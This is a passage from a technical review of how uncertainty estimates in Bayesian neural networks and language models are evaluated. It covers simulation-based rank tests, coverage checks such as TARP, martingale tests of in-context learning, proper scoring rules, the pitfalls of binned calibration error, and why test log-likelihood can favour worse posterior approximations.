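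The evidence is encouraging but selective. Sommer and Rügamer call the results exemplary, and two of the four rows come from a paper of which Sommer is the first author. Only those two rows compare sampling with a deep ensemble. In the language-model row, sampling improved detection but increased the loss on English text. Every stored sample also has to process every new input, so Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network. They call for methods that compress many samples into a few.

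These results are held-out scores, so they support sampling as a way to make good predictions but don't show how close the samples are to the model posterior. The recipe also gives up some of what made HMC a credible reference. Sommer and Rügamer advise against insisting on the accept-reject test in large networks, where it leads to very low acceptance rates, and they argue that too few samples and poor starting points usually cause larger errors than the finite steps do. Chains that start from trained networks may also stay close to them and so miss much the same regions as a deep ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale with a realistic amount of computation, and they describe sampling as another approximate method.

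## Consistency tests that need no reference posterior

If a long sampling run might not have converged, another method's agreement with it may only mean that the two share an error. Bayes' rule implies relations that every correct posterior satisfies, and evaluators can test these without computing the posterior. Any method that violates one of them, including HMC, contains an error.

### Ranking the true value among the posterior draws

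Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, test an inference method on invented datasets whose true parameters they know:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the likelihood, using that value.
3. Run the inference method on the dataset and collect L posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws lie below the true value. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
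5. Repeat with many simulated datasets and check whether all L + 1 ranks occur equally often.

The ranks should be uniform because, given the dataset, the true value and the exact posterior draws come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among them.

For example, suppose that an unknown mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the dataset is a single measurement y with noise of standard deviation 1. The correct posterior has mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71. With three draws per dataset, the ranks occur this often:

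| Reported posterior | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half the correct standard deviation | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Twice the correct standard deviation | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |

An overconfident method puts its draws too close together, so the true value falls outside all of them too often and the histogram of ranks is U-shaped. An underconfident method spreads its draws too widely, which produces a hump in the middle. If the posterior is shifted too high or too low, the histogram slopes.

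Talts and colleagues tried this on a linear regression with 10,000 simulated datasets and 100 draws for each. HMC produced uniform ranks, but an automatic form of variational inference failed badly on the slope parameter, even though linear regression is a very simple model. HMC also failed on a hierarchical model whose posterior narrows into a funnel, but it passed after they rewrote the model in different coordinates.

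### A method that ignores the data can pass

Suppose a method ignores the measurement and always returns the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so every rank still has a probability of 25% and the method passes.

The errors for positive and negative measurements cancel. When the measurement is positive, the true value tends to be above zero, and ranks 0 to 3 occur in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases. When the measurement is negative, the percentages are reversed.

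Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that this gap comes from ranking only the parameters. Many researchers had thought for years that it was inherent in the method. The method can also rank any quantity computed from the parameters and the data together. In the example, flipping the sign of the parameter whenever the measurement is negative makes the two halves add up instead of cancelling, and the overall frequencies become 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

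They recommend the joint likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset under a given parameter value, as a general choice. In a model with two unknown means and three data points, ranks of the likelihood detected the method that returns the prior within a handful of simulations. Detecting a method that ignored only one of the three points took about 20 simulations. With 20 data points and one ignored, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, because ignoring one point in 20 left the posterior almost correct.

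The joint likelihood also revealed a posterior that was correct for each mean separately but omitted the correlation between them, which ranks of the individual parameters did not reveal. Mean-field variational inference omits such correlations by design.

### Coverage, and why the regions should move

A related check uses credible regions. A 90% credible region contains 90% of the reported posterior probability, so over many simulated datasets it should contain the true parameter 90% of the time. Evaluators usually use the smallest such region, which contains the points of highest reported density.

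These highest-density regions have a blind spot. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, built a posterior whose centre was off by the right number of standard deviations overall, but in a way that depended on the true value. Highest-density coverage was perfect. They propose a test with random reference points, TARP, that works as follows:

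1. For each simulated dataset, choose a reference point in parameter space at random.
2. Compute the fraction of posterior draws that lie closer to the reference point than the true parameter does.
3. Check whether this fraction is uniform between 0 and 1 over many datasets.

With one parameter and a reference point to the left of all the draws and the true value, the fraction is the rank divided by L. TARP tests many parameters jointly, whereas the original rank test takes them one at a time. It also needs only draws, not posterior density values, which many image-generating models can't supply. TARP detected the constructed bias. With 500 simulations, it also distinguished an exact sampler from a slightly biased one in a 256-parameter problem, reconstructing a galaxy image distorted by gravity.

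A method that always returns the prior still passes TARP if the reference points are independent of the data. Lemos and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 simulated datasets, then showed that the test detects the failure when each reference point is placed near the first measurement in its dataset. They prove that a posterior with correct coverage for every possible way of placing the regions must be exact, so they call the test sufficient. But a real run uses only one random placement scheme, so "sufficient" overstates what a user can conclude from passing it.

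The choice of distance also affects how sensitive TARP is. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) advises putting the parameters on a sensible common scale to increase sensitivity, and warns that errors can average out over the full range of simulated data.

### Neural estimators in simulation-based science

The largest body of results comes from sciences in which researchers can simulate a process but cannot write down its likelihood. These researchers train a neural network on simulations to estimate the posterior over physical parameters, such as the masses of two colliding black holes.

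In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) measured the coverage of highest-density regions on seven problems, with training budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Every type of algorithm they benchmarked was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with small budgets, but large budgets did not always prevent it. Averaging five independently trained networks consistently raised coverage above that of a typical single network, but some of these ensembles were still overconfident.

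Hermans and colleagues argue that in science a posterior that is too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow, because a narrow one can rule out the true value. But coverage alone is a poor target, since the prior has perfect coverage and contains no information from the data. They therefore recommend reporting how much an estimator has learned as well as its coverage.

The study also reports the computing time these tests need. Some of the networks were "amortised", meaning that once trained they give a posterior for any new observation without further fitting. Testing one such method took about 200 CPU days on average. Testing a method that starts afresh for each observation took about 2,800, even though the researchers used only 300 observations per setting instead of at least 5,000. For methods that start afresh, the test also evaluates only the procedure in general, not the particular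 posterior that a scientist will use.

### Bayesian neural networks

Testing a Bayesian neural network with simulated datasets normally takes a lot of computation, because each dataset requires a new round of inference. Repeating Izmailov and colleagues' HMC run on a thousand simulated datasets would take as much computation as 60 billion epochs of training.

The choice of what to rank also matters. A test that ranks individual weights would fail a sampler that stays in one ordering of the hidden units, even if its predictions were perfect. Kobialka and colleagues' analysis suggests that single weights in a wide network keep nearly their prior distribution. If so, the test could also pass a method that had learned nothing.

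Ranking predictions avoids both problems. The evaluator draws a network from the prior, uses it to label the training inputs, and runs the inference method on those labels. The evaluator then ranks the original network's output on a new input among the outputs of the sampled networks.

Published rank tests of this kind on Bayesian neural networks are hard to find. Wenzel and colleagues ran a related check of their sampler on small networks, also using data generated from the prior.

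The nearest coverage results come from simulation-based science. *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) argues that many networks fit a small set of simulations equally well but disagree on new data, so ignoring uncertainty about the weights leads to miscalibration. According to *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), Bayesian neural networks gave consistently cautious posteriors with as few as ten or so simulations, but could need orders of magnitude more data to reach the same predictive power. These tests concern the posterior over the physical parameters, which can be suitably cautious even when the posterior over the weights is badly wrong.

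### Feeding a predictor its own outcomes

Language models have no explicit prior to draw from, but they do predict sequences, and a sequence of predictions has a consistency condition of its own. Take someone with a flat prior over a coin's chance of heads who has seen one toss, a head. The probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. If this person imagines the next toss, it comes up heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is

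2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

so imagined tosses do not change the forecast on average. This is the martingale property. For observations z₁ to zₙ whose order doesn't matter, it requires that

p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

for every k. A predictor whose average forecast drifts as it generates its own data acts as if it had received evidence when there was none.

The property also gives meaning to a language model's epistemic uncertainty. If it holds, the model's forecast converges to a limit as each generated sequence grows, and the spread of these limits across repeated runs serves as a posterior.

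*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested language models by having them continue sequences of coin tosses, draws from a normal distribution, or short patient records. The range of acceptable drift came from an ordinary Bayesian model run through the same procedure. After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within this range over 25 generated tosses, but GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more common over 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated on the normal data, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did on the patient records.

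They also checked how fast the spread shrank as the models received more coin tosses. It shrank more slowly than under Bayes' rule for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. This seems right for exact Bayesian prediction, but failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than failures over short ones. A model with a 1% chance of failing at each step has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore concentrate on short sequences. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that the failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but points out that a model's total log loss over a sequence can still be close to that of a Bayesian predictor.

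Later work used ordinary questions instead of synthetic data. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers left in the prompt. In their main example, the average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with answers sampled in the usual way reduced the drift, and fine-tuning the model to match its own later forecasts reduced it further.

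Some of the early drift may come from the unusual instruction rather than unstable beliefs. On one common-sense benchmark, Llama was 78% accurate when asked directly but 50% accurate when asked to list answers without being given any to start from.

Less drift did not reliably mean better probabilities. On the same benchmark, calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.13 with no starting answers to 0.20 with five. On a set of science questions, it fell from 0.16 to 0.13.

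*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to reasoning. It measures whether a model's initial belief predicts which way further reasoning will move that belief. A Bayesian reasoner's initial belief should not predict this, and a model that regularly becomes surer of whatever it first believed is entrenching its opinion.

### Does uncertainty respond as it should?

Other tests check whether epistemic uncertainty behaves as expected. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, say it should fall as the training set grows, rise as the model gets more parameters, and be higher on inputs unlike the training data. They tested deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout and found violations of all three expectations.

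- **Training data.** For an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, uncertainty fell with more data only above about 1,000 images. Below that it rose as images were added. Smaller, fully connected networks behaved as expected on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10.
- **Model size.** On the digits, wider networks reported less epistemic uncertainty, not more. On CIFAR-10 the relationship changed direction, and large networks trained on few images, where one would expect the most uncertainty, reported little. This is the "hole" of the title.
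- **Unfamiliar inputs.** For networks trained on CIFAR-10, uncertainty separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones worse than chance in two regions: large networks with little data and small networks with a lot.

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) retrained models on between 1% and 100% of their data and found that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty rose with more data for all models. These estimates should not depend on the size of the training set.

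A failed test has at least three possible causes: the approximation, the model and the expectation itself. The expectation that more training data will not raise average epistemic uncertainty can be proved if the datasets come from the network's own prior and inference is exact. Averaged over such datasets, the posterior equals the prior, so the average aleatoric part is the same at every dataset size. Total entropy cannot rise on average with more data, so the average epistemic part must fall or stay level.

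Nothing guarantees this for a single dataset. Someone with a Beta(9,1) prior, who is fairly sure that a coin nearly always lands heads, has a standard deviation of 0.09 for its chance of heads. Seeing one tail correctly raises it to 0.11. Photographs are also not draws from a network's prior, so even an exact posterior might violate the expectation on CIFAR-10. Fellaji and Pennerath did not test an exact posterior. Repeating their experiment on data simulated from the prior would settle whether the approximations are to blame.

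The expectation that larger models should be more uncertain is even weaker. Adding weights may not let a network represent any new functions. Kobialka and colleagues, for example, analyse a linear network that can represent the same set of straight lines however many hidden units it has. A larger network also has a different prior, and no theorem guarantees that its posterior will be more uncertain.

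Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that the approximation is at fault. A wide network may act like an average over many smaller networks inside it. Such averages differ little from one another, so an ensemble of wide networks would show little disagreement even if the smaller networks inside each one disagree strongly. Kirsch reproduced the collapse by building ensembles of ensembles, and recovered some of the lost uncertainty by extracting smaller networks from large ones. These results make the explanation plausible, but it doesn't obviously account for the odd behaviour below 1,000 images.

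A method can also be trained to show the expected behaviour. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) introduces "conflictual" ensembles, which are designed so that uncertainty falls with more data. They also met the expectation about model size, though the paper does not explain why. If a method was built to pass such a test, passing is little evidence that its uncertainty is right for any particular input.

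### Why no test is sufficient

An exact posterior has uniform ranks and correct coverage on data from its own model, and an exact Bayesian predictor has the martingale property when the order of the data doesn't matter, so all three are necessary conditions. The expectation about training data must hold only on average, under the conditions above, and the expectation about model size is a rule of thumb.

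Trivial methods can also pass each of these tests. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 50%, regardless of the data, satisfies the martingale property exactly because its predictions never change. A score equal to one divided by the number of training examples always falls as data grow.

Stronger versions would rule these out, but nobody can run them in full. Modrák and colleagues prove that ranking a single quantity, the ratio of the correct posterior density to the reported one, would detect any wrong posterior, but computing that ratio requires the correct posterior. For sequences, checking that a predictor gives every reordering of the data the same probability would establish that it is Bayesian with respect to some prior, but that prior could be absurd.

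Rank and coverage tests also don't check the model's assumptions, because they use data simulated from the model itself. With the standard prior that Wenzel and colleagues criticised, nearly all the images in a simulated dataset would be labelled with the same few classes. A sampler could pass every rank test on such datasets and still give poor uncertainty estimates on real photographs.

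## Scoring predictions against held-out labels

Unlike simulated data, held-out labels can show whether a model suits the real world, because they come from it. They are also easy to obtain, since researchers can set aside part of almost any dataset for testing.

### The log score and the Brier score

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predictive distribution once the label is known. If the distribution gives class k the probability q_k, and the actual label is y, the two most common rules are

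log score = −log q_y

Brier score = Σ_k (q_k − 1[k = y])²

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. The log score is the log loss of earlier sections. Lower is better for both. Test log-likelihood is the average log score with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

A score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true conditional distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. To see that both scores are strictly proper, let p*_k be the true probability of class k and average over the labels that could occur:

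expected Brier score = Σ_k (q_k − p*_k)² + Σ_k p*_k(1 − p*_k)

expected log score = Σ_k p*_k log(p*_k / q_k) − Σ_k p*_k log p*_k

Only the first term on each line depends on the forecast. In the Brier score it is a sum of squares, which is zero only if q = p*. In the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, the divergence is at least −log Σ_k q_k ≥ 0 and equals zero only if q = p*.

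Jiménez and colleagues point out that the expected value of every strictly proper score splits into regret, which comes from the forecast differing from the true probability, and a remainder that no forecaster could avoid. For a blurred photograph with a true "dog" probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.50, of which 0.08 is regret and 0.42 is unavoidable.

The second term is unknown for real data, so an average Brier score of 0.42 could come from perfect forecasts of noisy labels or poor forecasts of clean ones. But the second term is the same for every method tested on the same inputs, so the difference between two methods' average scores estimates the difference in their average regret. Held-out labels can therefore show which of two methods predicts better, but not how far the better one is from p*(y|x).

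### Calibration error and interval coverage

To compute the expected calibration error, evaluators sort N predictions into bins by their forecast probability. If bin m contains n_m predictions with an average forecast of c_m, and the outcome happened in a fraction f_m of these cases, then

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |f_m − c_m|

With more than two classes, the usual version considers only the class with the highest probability, so f_m is the accuracy in the bin.

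In regression, the corresponding check is interval coverage, the share of test outcomes that fall inside the model's 95% prediction intervals. It should be close to 95%. Evaluators usually also report the average width of the intervals, because narrower intervals are more useful at the same coverage.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual inputs. Suppose that half of a large set of photographs have a true "dog" probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. One forecaster gives the true probabilities, and the other always gives the base rate, 0.5:

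| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True probabilities | 0 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Coverage has the same weakness here as in simulations. A model can achieve 95% coverage by giving every input the same interval, one that contains the middle 95% of all outcomes.

The number of bins also changes the measured calibration error. Suppose a network forecasts 0.65 for a group of photographs of which 90% are dogs, and 0.75 for a second group of equal size of which 50% are dogs. With two bins, split at 0.5, both groups fall in the same bin, where the average forecast is 0.70 and 70% of the photographs are dogs, so the calibration error is 0. With ten bins, the groups fall in different bins and the error is 0.25.

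Too many bins cause the opposite problem, because each bin then holds few labels and its frequency is noisy. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. With 10,000 labels and equal bins across that range, the expected calibration errors are approximately:

| Number of bins | True probabilities | Always 0.5 |
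| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| One for each distinct forecast | 0.48 | 0.004 |

The forecaster who knows the exact probabilities scores worse than the one who knows only the base rate, and the gap grows with the number of bins. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the calibration measures they knew of, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the labels are.

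The number of bins can affect comparisons between real networks. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one small architecture on different subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and plotted the calibration error of many checkpoints against predictive quality. The trend reversed when they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000.

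### Calibration measures that favour the truth

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) introduced truthfulness, a requirement that rules out this failure. A measure is truthful if forecasters minimise their expected measured error by reporting the true probabilities. Truthfulness alone is not enough, since a measure that is always zero is also truthful.

Hartline and colleagues constructed the first perfectly truthful measure that also detects miscalibration in large samples. It works as follows:

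1. Choose a boundary between 0 and 1 at random and split the forecasts into two bins there.
2. In each bin, add up the forecasts, subtract the number of times the outcome occurred, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts, T.
4. Average over all possible boundaries.

The measure differs from the usual squared error mainly in that it does not divide by the size of each bin. As a result, its expected value is the same measure computed with the true probabilities in place of the labels, plus (1/T²) Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t), where p_t is the true probability for input t. The added term does not depend on the forecasts, and the first term is zero for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

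Lu and colleagues extended the approach to several classes. They found that applying a truthful two-class measure to the top-class probability does not give a truthful measure, because a forecaster can affect which outcomes count by changing which class has the highest probability. Adding the error rate divided by the number of test examples fixes this. Their truthful measures showed the same trend across the CIFAR-100 checkpoints with 5 bins as with 2,000.

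Truthful measures still separate informed from uninformed forecasters only weakly. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected error on Hartline and colleagues' measure is 0.241/T for the true probabilities and 0.250/T for a constant forecast of 0.5. This 4% gap is much smaller than the variation from one test set to another. The Brier scores are 0.481 and 0.500, and with 10,000 labels that difference is about ten times its standard error. A proper score is therefore better for choosing between methods, while calibration error is more useful for diagnosing a single method.

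### What one label cannot reveal

Proper scores and calibration errors both take a predictive distribution as input. To score a second-order distribution, evaluators usually average it first, which removes its spread. This is why, in the earlier example, being certain that θ, the probability of "dog", is 0.7 got the same log loss as being undecided between 0.5 and 0.9.

An alternative is to score each possible value of θ separately and then average the scores. With the Brier score and two classes, this gives

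E[2(θ − y)²] = 2(E[θ] − y)² + 2 Var[θ]

where y is 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". Now the spread matters, but it always makes the score worse. The person who hesitates between 0.5 and 0.9 loses an extra 0.08 whatever the label is, and could avoid that loss by claiming to be certain of 0.7.

Bengs and colleagues examined this problem in 2022 because evidential networks train on losses of this kind. They set two requirements for a second-order loss. As the number of observations grows, the uncertainty of the distribution that minimises the loss must not rise on average, and must fall at some point. With unlimited data, that distribution must also converge to certainty about the true probabilities. They proved three results for repeated independent draws from one fixed distribution, as when tossing a coin:

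- If the underlying score is convex, as the Brier and log scores are, the averaged loss fails. Complete certainty minimises it at every sample size, even after a single toss.
- Some losses add a penalty for departing from a uniform second-order distribution, multiplied by a weight λ. If λ is too small, complete certainty is still optimal at every sample size. This proof requires that averaging the score over any spread-out distribution costs at least some fixed amount more than scoring its mean.
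- If λ is too large, the distribution never converges to certainty. This proof requires a strictly proper score that changes smoothly enough near the truth.

They also simulated how λ affects the result. After 1,000 tosses, the entropy of the loss-minimising distribution over the chance of heads was as follows, on a scale where a uniform distribution has 9.97 bits:

| λ | Fair coin | Coin with a 5% chance of heads |
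| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.87 | 4.85 |
| 0.5 | 5.98 | 5.93 |
| 1 | 6.43 | 6.33 |
| 10 | 8.19 | 7.51 |

For comparison, Bayes' rule with a flat prior gives about 6.0 bits for the fair coin and 4.8 for the biased one. Matching these figures would take a λ of about 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.1 for the biased one, so the right λ depends on the probability the learner is estimating.

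The 2022 theorems cover only losses that researchers had already proposed. The 2023 sequel addresses all losses of the form L(Q, y). None can give a learner a strict incentive to report its actual second-order distribution Q. Suppose that two learners hold different second-order distributions with the same mean. They agree on the probability of every label, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If one report is the unique best choice for the first learner, it is also the unique best choice for the second, so at least one of them must misreport to minimize its expected loss. This argument requires no assumption about the shape of the loss, only that the learner reports on one label at a time.

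Bengs and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that a loss cannot even be proper if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss varies almost continuously with the report and is lower exactly when the report gives the observed label a higher mean probability. The second is that some report gets a lower loss than another despite giving the observed label a lower mean probability, and the loss does not treat errors on different classes too unequally. The theorem seems too strong for the first condition. With two classes, the Brier score of the averaged prediction meets that condition, yet an honest report minimises it, as does any other report with the same mean. The sequel gives a similar theorem for regression and shows that a widely used loss for evidential regression meets one of its conditions.

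Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, tries to check the spread through calibration. The paper calls a method epistemically calibrated if the mean forecast equals the observed frequency among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a network's mean forecast that a photograph shows a dog is 0.7 for two equally large groups of photographs, with a narrow spread for one group and a wide spread for the other. If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second show dogs, the network is calibrated overall but fails the stricter test.

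However, the test does not check whether the spread has the right size. Hoarau also formulates the criterion in terms of variance. The expected squared distance between the possible values of θ and the observed frequency f must equal the reported variance:

E[(f − θ)²] = (f − E[θ])² + Var[θ] = Var[θ]

The variance cancels, which leaves f = E[θ], so a method with correct means passes with any spread. In a related result, Hoarau proves that the spread of an epistemically calibrated method contains no information about the label beyond what the mean provides.

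### Ten inference methods on small problems

Researchers have often taken a high test log-likelihood as evidence that a method approximates the model posterior well, even though scores depend only on the averaged prediction. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, using problems small enough to run HMC as the reference. They compared ten methods on two regression tasks with one input, using a network with a single layer of 50 hidden units, and on two classification tasks with two inputs.

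In the first regression task, the outcomes follow the curve 0.1x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 80 training inputs lie between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4, leaving a gap in the middle, and the 200 test inputs cover the whole range from −4 to 4. In the second task, the curve is −(1 + x) sin(1.2x), the noise is lower, and the prior suits the data better. 80 training inputs lie on either side of a middle region that contains only two more.

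| Method | Log-likelihood, gap task | Interval width, gap task | Log-likelihood, matched task | Coverage, matched task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC (reference) | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 86% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 86% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | −0.28 | 2.06 | −3.60 | 75% |
| Black-box α-divergence | −0.48 | 3.21 | −5.41 | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.33 | 2.12 | −5.99 | 60% |
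| Ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 84% |
| Bayes by Hypernet | −0.34 | 2.31 | −12.55 | 65% |
| Multiplicative normalising flows | −0.30 | 2.04 | −13.85 | 63% |
| Matrix-variate Gaussian | −0.34 | 2.45 | −26.69 | 64% |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 46% |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 32% |

On the gap task, the best log-likelihood came from probabilistic backpropagation, a fast method that fits an independent normal distribution to each weight. It badly understated the posterior's spread. Its 95% intervals averaged 2.01 wide, and noise alone would make them 1.96 wide, so they included almost no uncertainty about the curve itself. HMC's intervals widened in the gap because the prior allows many curves there. Stochastic-gradient HMC, whose predictions looked most like HMC's, had the worst log-likelihood.

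The narrow predictions scored better because the true curve happens to be almost flat in the gap, running from −0.1 to 0.1, and the mean from probabilistic backpropagation was also there. HMC had the same mean but spread more probability over curves that turned out to be wrong. Yao and colleagues attribute the better score to luck in where the data fell, not to better inference.

The scoring probably exaggerated the effect. The test outcomes were apparently noise-free, because the typical error of probabilistic backpropagation was 0.12, which would be impossible if they contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Noisy outcomes would sometimes have fallen far from the curve, where wider distributions score better. Noise-free outcomes would also explain why coverage could not distinguish the eleven methods, which all had 100% coverage on this task.

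The ranking changed completely on the matched task. The curve swings in the middle, where data are sparse, and probabilistic backpropagation made confident predictions there that were far off. It scored worst, while HMC and stochastic-gradient HMC scored best, too close together to rank. Scores reflected the quality of the approximation much better on this task, but not perfectly. The α-divergence method scored better than the ensemble although its typical error was about twice as large (1.86 against 0.90).

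The classification results were similar. When the two classes were far apart, every method had 100% accuracy and a log-likelihood between −0.03 and 0, though all except stochastic-gradient HMC understated the uncertainty. When the classes overlapped, the matrix-variate Gaussian had the highest accuracy, 86%, but its log-likelihood was −2.36, compared with −0.34 for HMC.

Yao and colleagues conclude that scores don't separate how well the model suits the data from how accurate the inference is. They suggest comparing inference methods on synthetic data for which the exact posterior predicts well. This is sound for small networks, but checking that the exact posterior predicts well requires already having a trustworthy posterior.

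### Better scores from worse posteriors

In Yao and colleagues' gap task, a posterior that was too narrow got the better score. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, found that a posterior that is too wide can also score better, even in linear regression, where the exact posterior can be calculated from a formula.

In one example, the noise in the data grows with the input, but the model's noise is constant. The exact posterior gives a 95% interval of 0.63 to 1.07 for the slope, whose true value is 1. Widening the posterior improves the test log-likelihood because the wider predictions cover more of the noisy points. The version with the best score has an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so a researcher who chose it could no longer conclude that the input has any effect.

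A worse posterior approximation can score better on held-out labels even when no one has widened it on purpose. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data with SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training. Of the five learning rates they tried, the one with the best test log-likelihood gave the worst approximation. Its interval for the slope was −4.46 to 0.74, while the exact posterior's interval was −1.96 to −1.79.

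Both models were misspecified, but a third example used the correct model with only ten data points. Two widened approximations still scored significantly better than the exact posterior. With so little data, the posterior may be centred away from the true values, and widening it moves probability towards them. The true parameters were also unusual, lying in the outermost 2.5% of the prior. Averaged over many tasks drawn from the prior, the exact posterior would have the best expected score, because its prediction would then be the true distribution of the next outcome given the data.

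Deshpande and colleagues attribute these results to a difference in what the comparisons measure. Test log-likelihood estimates how close a method's predictions are to the process that generated the data, whereas fidelity measures how close they are to the exact posterior's predictions. The two measures agree only if the exact posterior itself predicts almost perfectly.

A higher log-likelihood doesn't guarantee better results on other predictive measures either. Deshpande and colleagues generated data around a straight line, with more extreme errors than a normal distribution would produce. A model with the right line but normal errors had a test log-likelihood of −1.420 and a typical error of 1.000. A model with the right error distribution but a line shifted by 0.45 had a higher log-likelihood, −1.389, but also a larger typical error, 1.025. With 395,000 test points, neither difference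 was due to chance.

### When prediction is the goal

Many users have no interest in the posterior. If a hospital wants accurate risk estimates, a method with a better score is better for that purpose, even if it approximates the posterior badly. Deshpande and colleagues accept this defence. They note that many arguments for basing decisions on the exact posterior assume that the model is correct, which nobody can rely on in practice. The poor results of faithful posteriors on corrupted images also support the defence.

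The choice of score should follow from the decision the forecasts will inform. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) shows how to turn almost any decision problem into a proper score by using the loss from taking the action that looks best under the forecast. For a hospital deciding whether to order a second scan, this would be the loss from unnecessary scans and missed tumours. The log score is a reasonable default when the decisions are unknown.

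The defence is convincing for inputs like those in the test set but weaker for rare or new inputs, where epistemic uncertainty matters most. Probabilistic backpropagation scored 0.17 better than HMC on the gap task and 105 worse on the matched one. In both cases the training data contained little information about the middle region, so a user could not have known in advance which result to expect.

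### What can be proved without ground truth

Some evaluators only need an uncertainty score to rank predictions from most to least reliable. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025; first appeared in 2024) proves that ordinary test labels are a legitimate way to check this ranking. The paper studies a common metric it calls UQ-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

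A score provably maximises UQ-AUC if and only if it ranks inputs in the same order as the classifier's true probability of error, 1 − p*(ŷ|x), where ŷ is the predicted class. Nobody can observe this probability, but each test label shows whether the classifier made an error, and ranking inputs by their true probability of error is the best way to separate errors from correct predictions. This result assumes two classes, a fixed classifier, unlimited test examples, and test data from the same distribution as the training data.

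UQ-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. It also evaluates how well the scores rank the total risk of error, not epistemic uncertainty. Suppose half of a set of photographs have random labels, and the network has learned this. The other half have clean labels, but the network was trained on few similar examples and gets 10% of them wrong. A score that measured only epistemic uncertainty, with one value for each half, would rank the second half as more uncertain. Its UQ-AUC would be 0.26, well below the 0.5 of random guessing.

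Pignet and colleagues introduce a second metric, the UQ-C-index, which replaces the record of right and wrong predictions with one minus the probability the network assigned to the observed label. The scores that maximise it rank inputs by how little probability the network assigns to the truly most likely class.

They tested both metrics on synthetic data and on three real datasets, where the spread of several people's labels stood in for the true probabilities. For each uncertainty method or network, they measured how well its scores matched the target ranking, and then correlated this with the metric:

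| Dataset | UQ-AUC with its target | UQ-C-index with its target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 0.95 | 0.996 |
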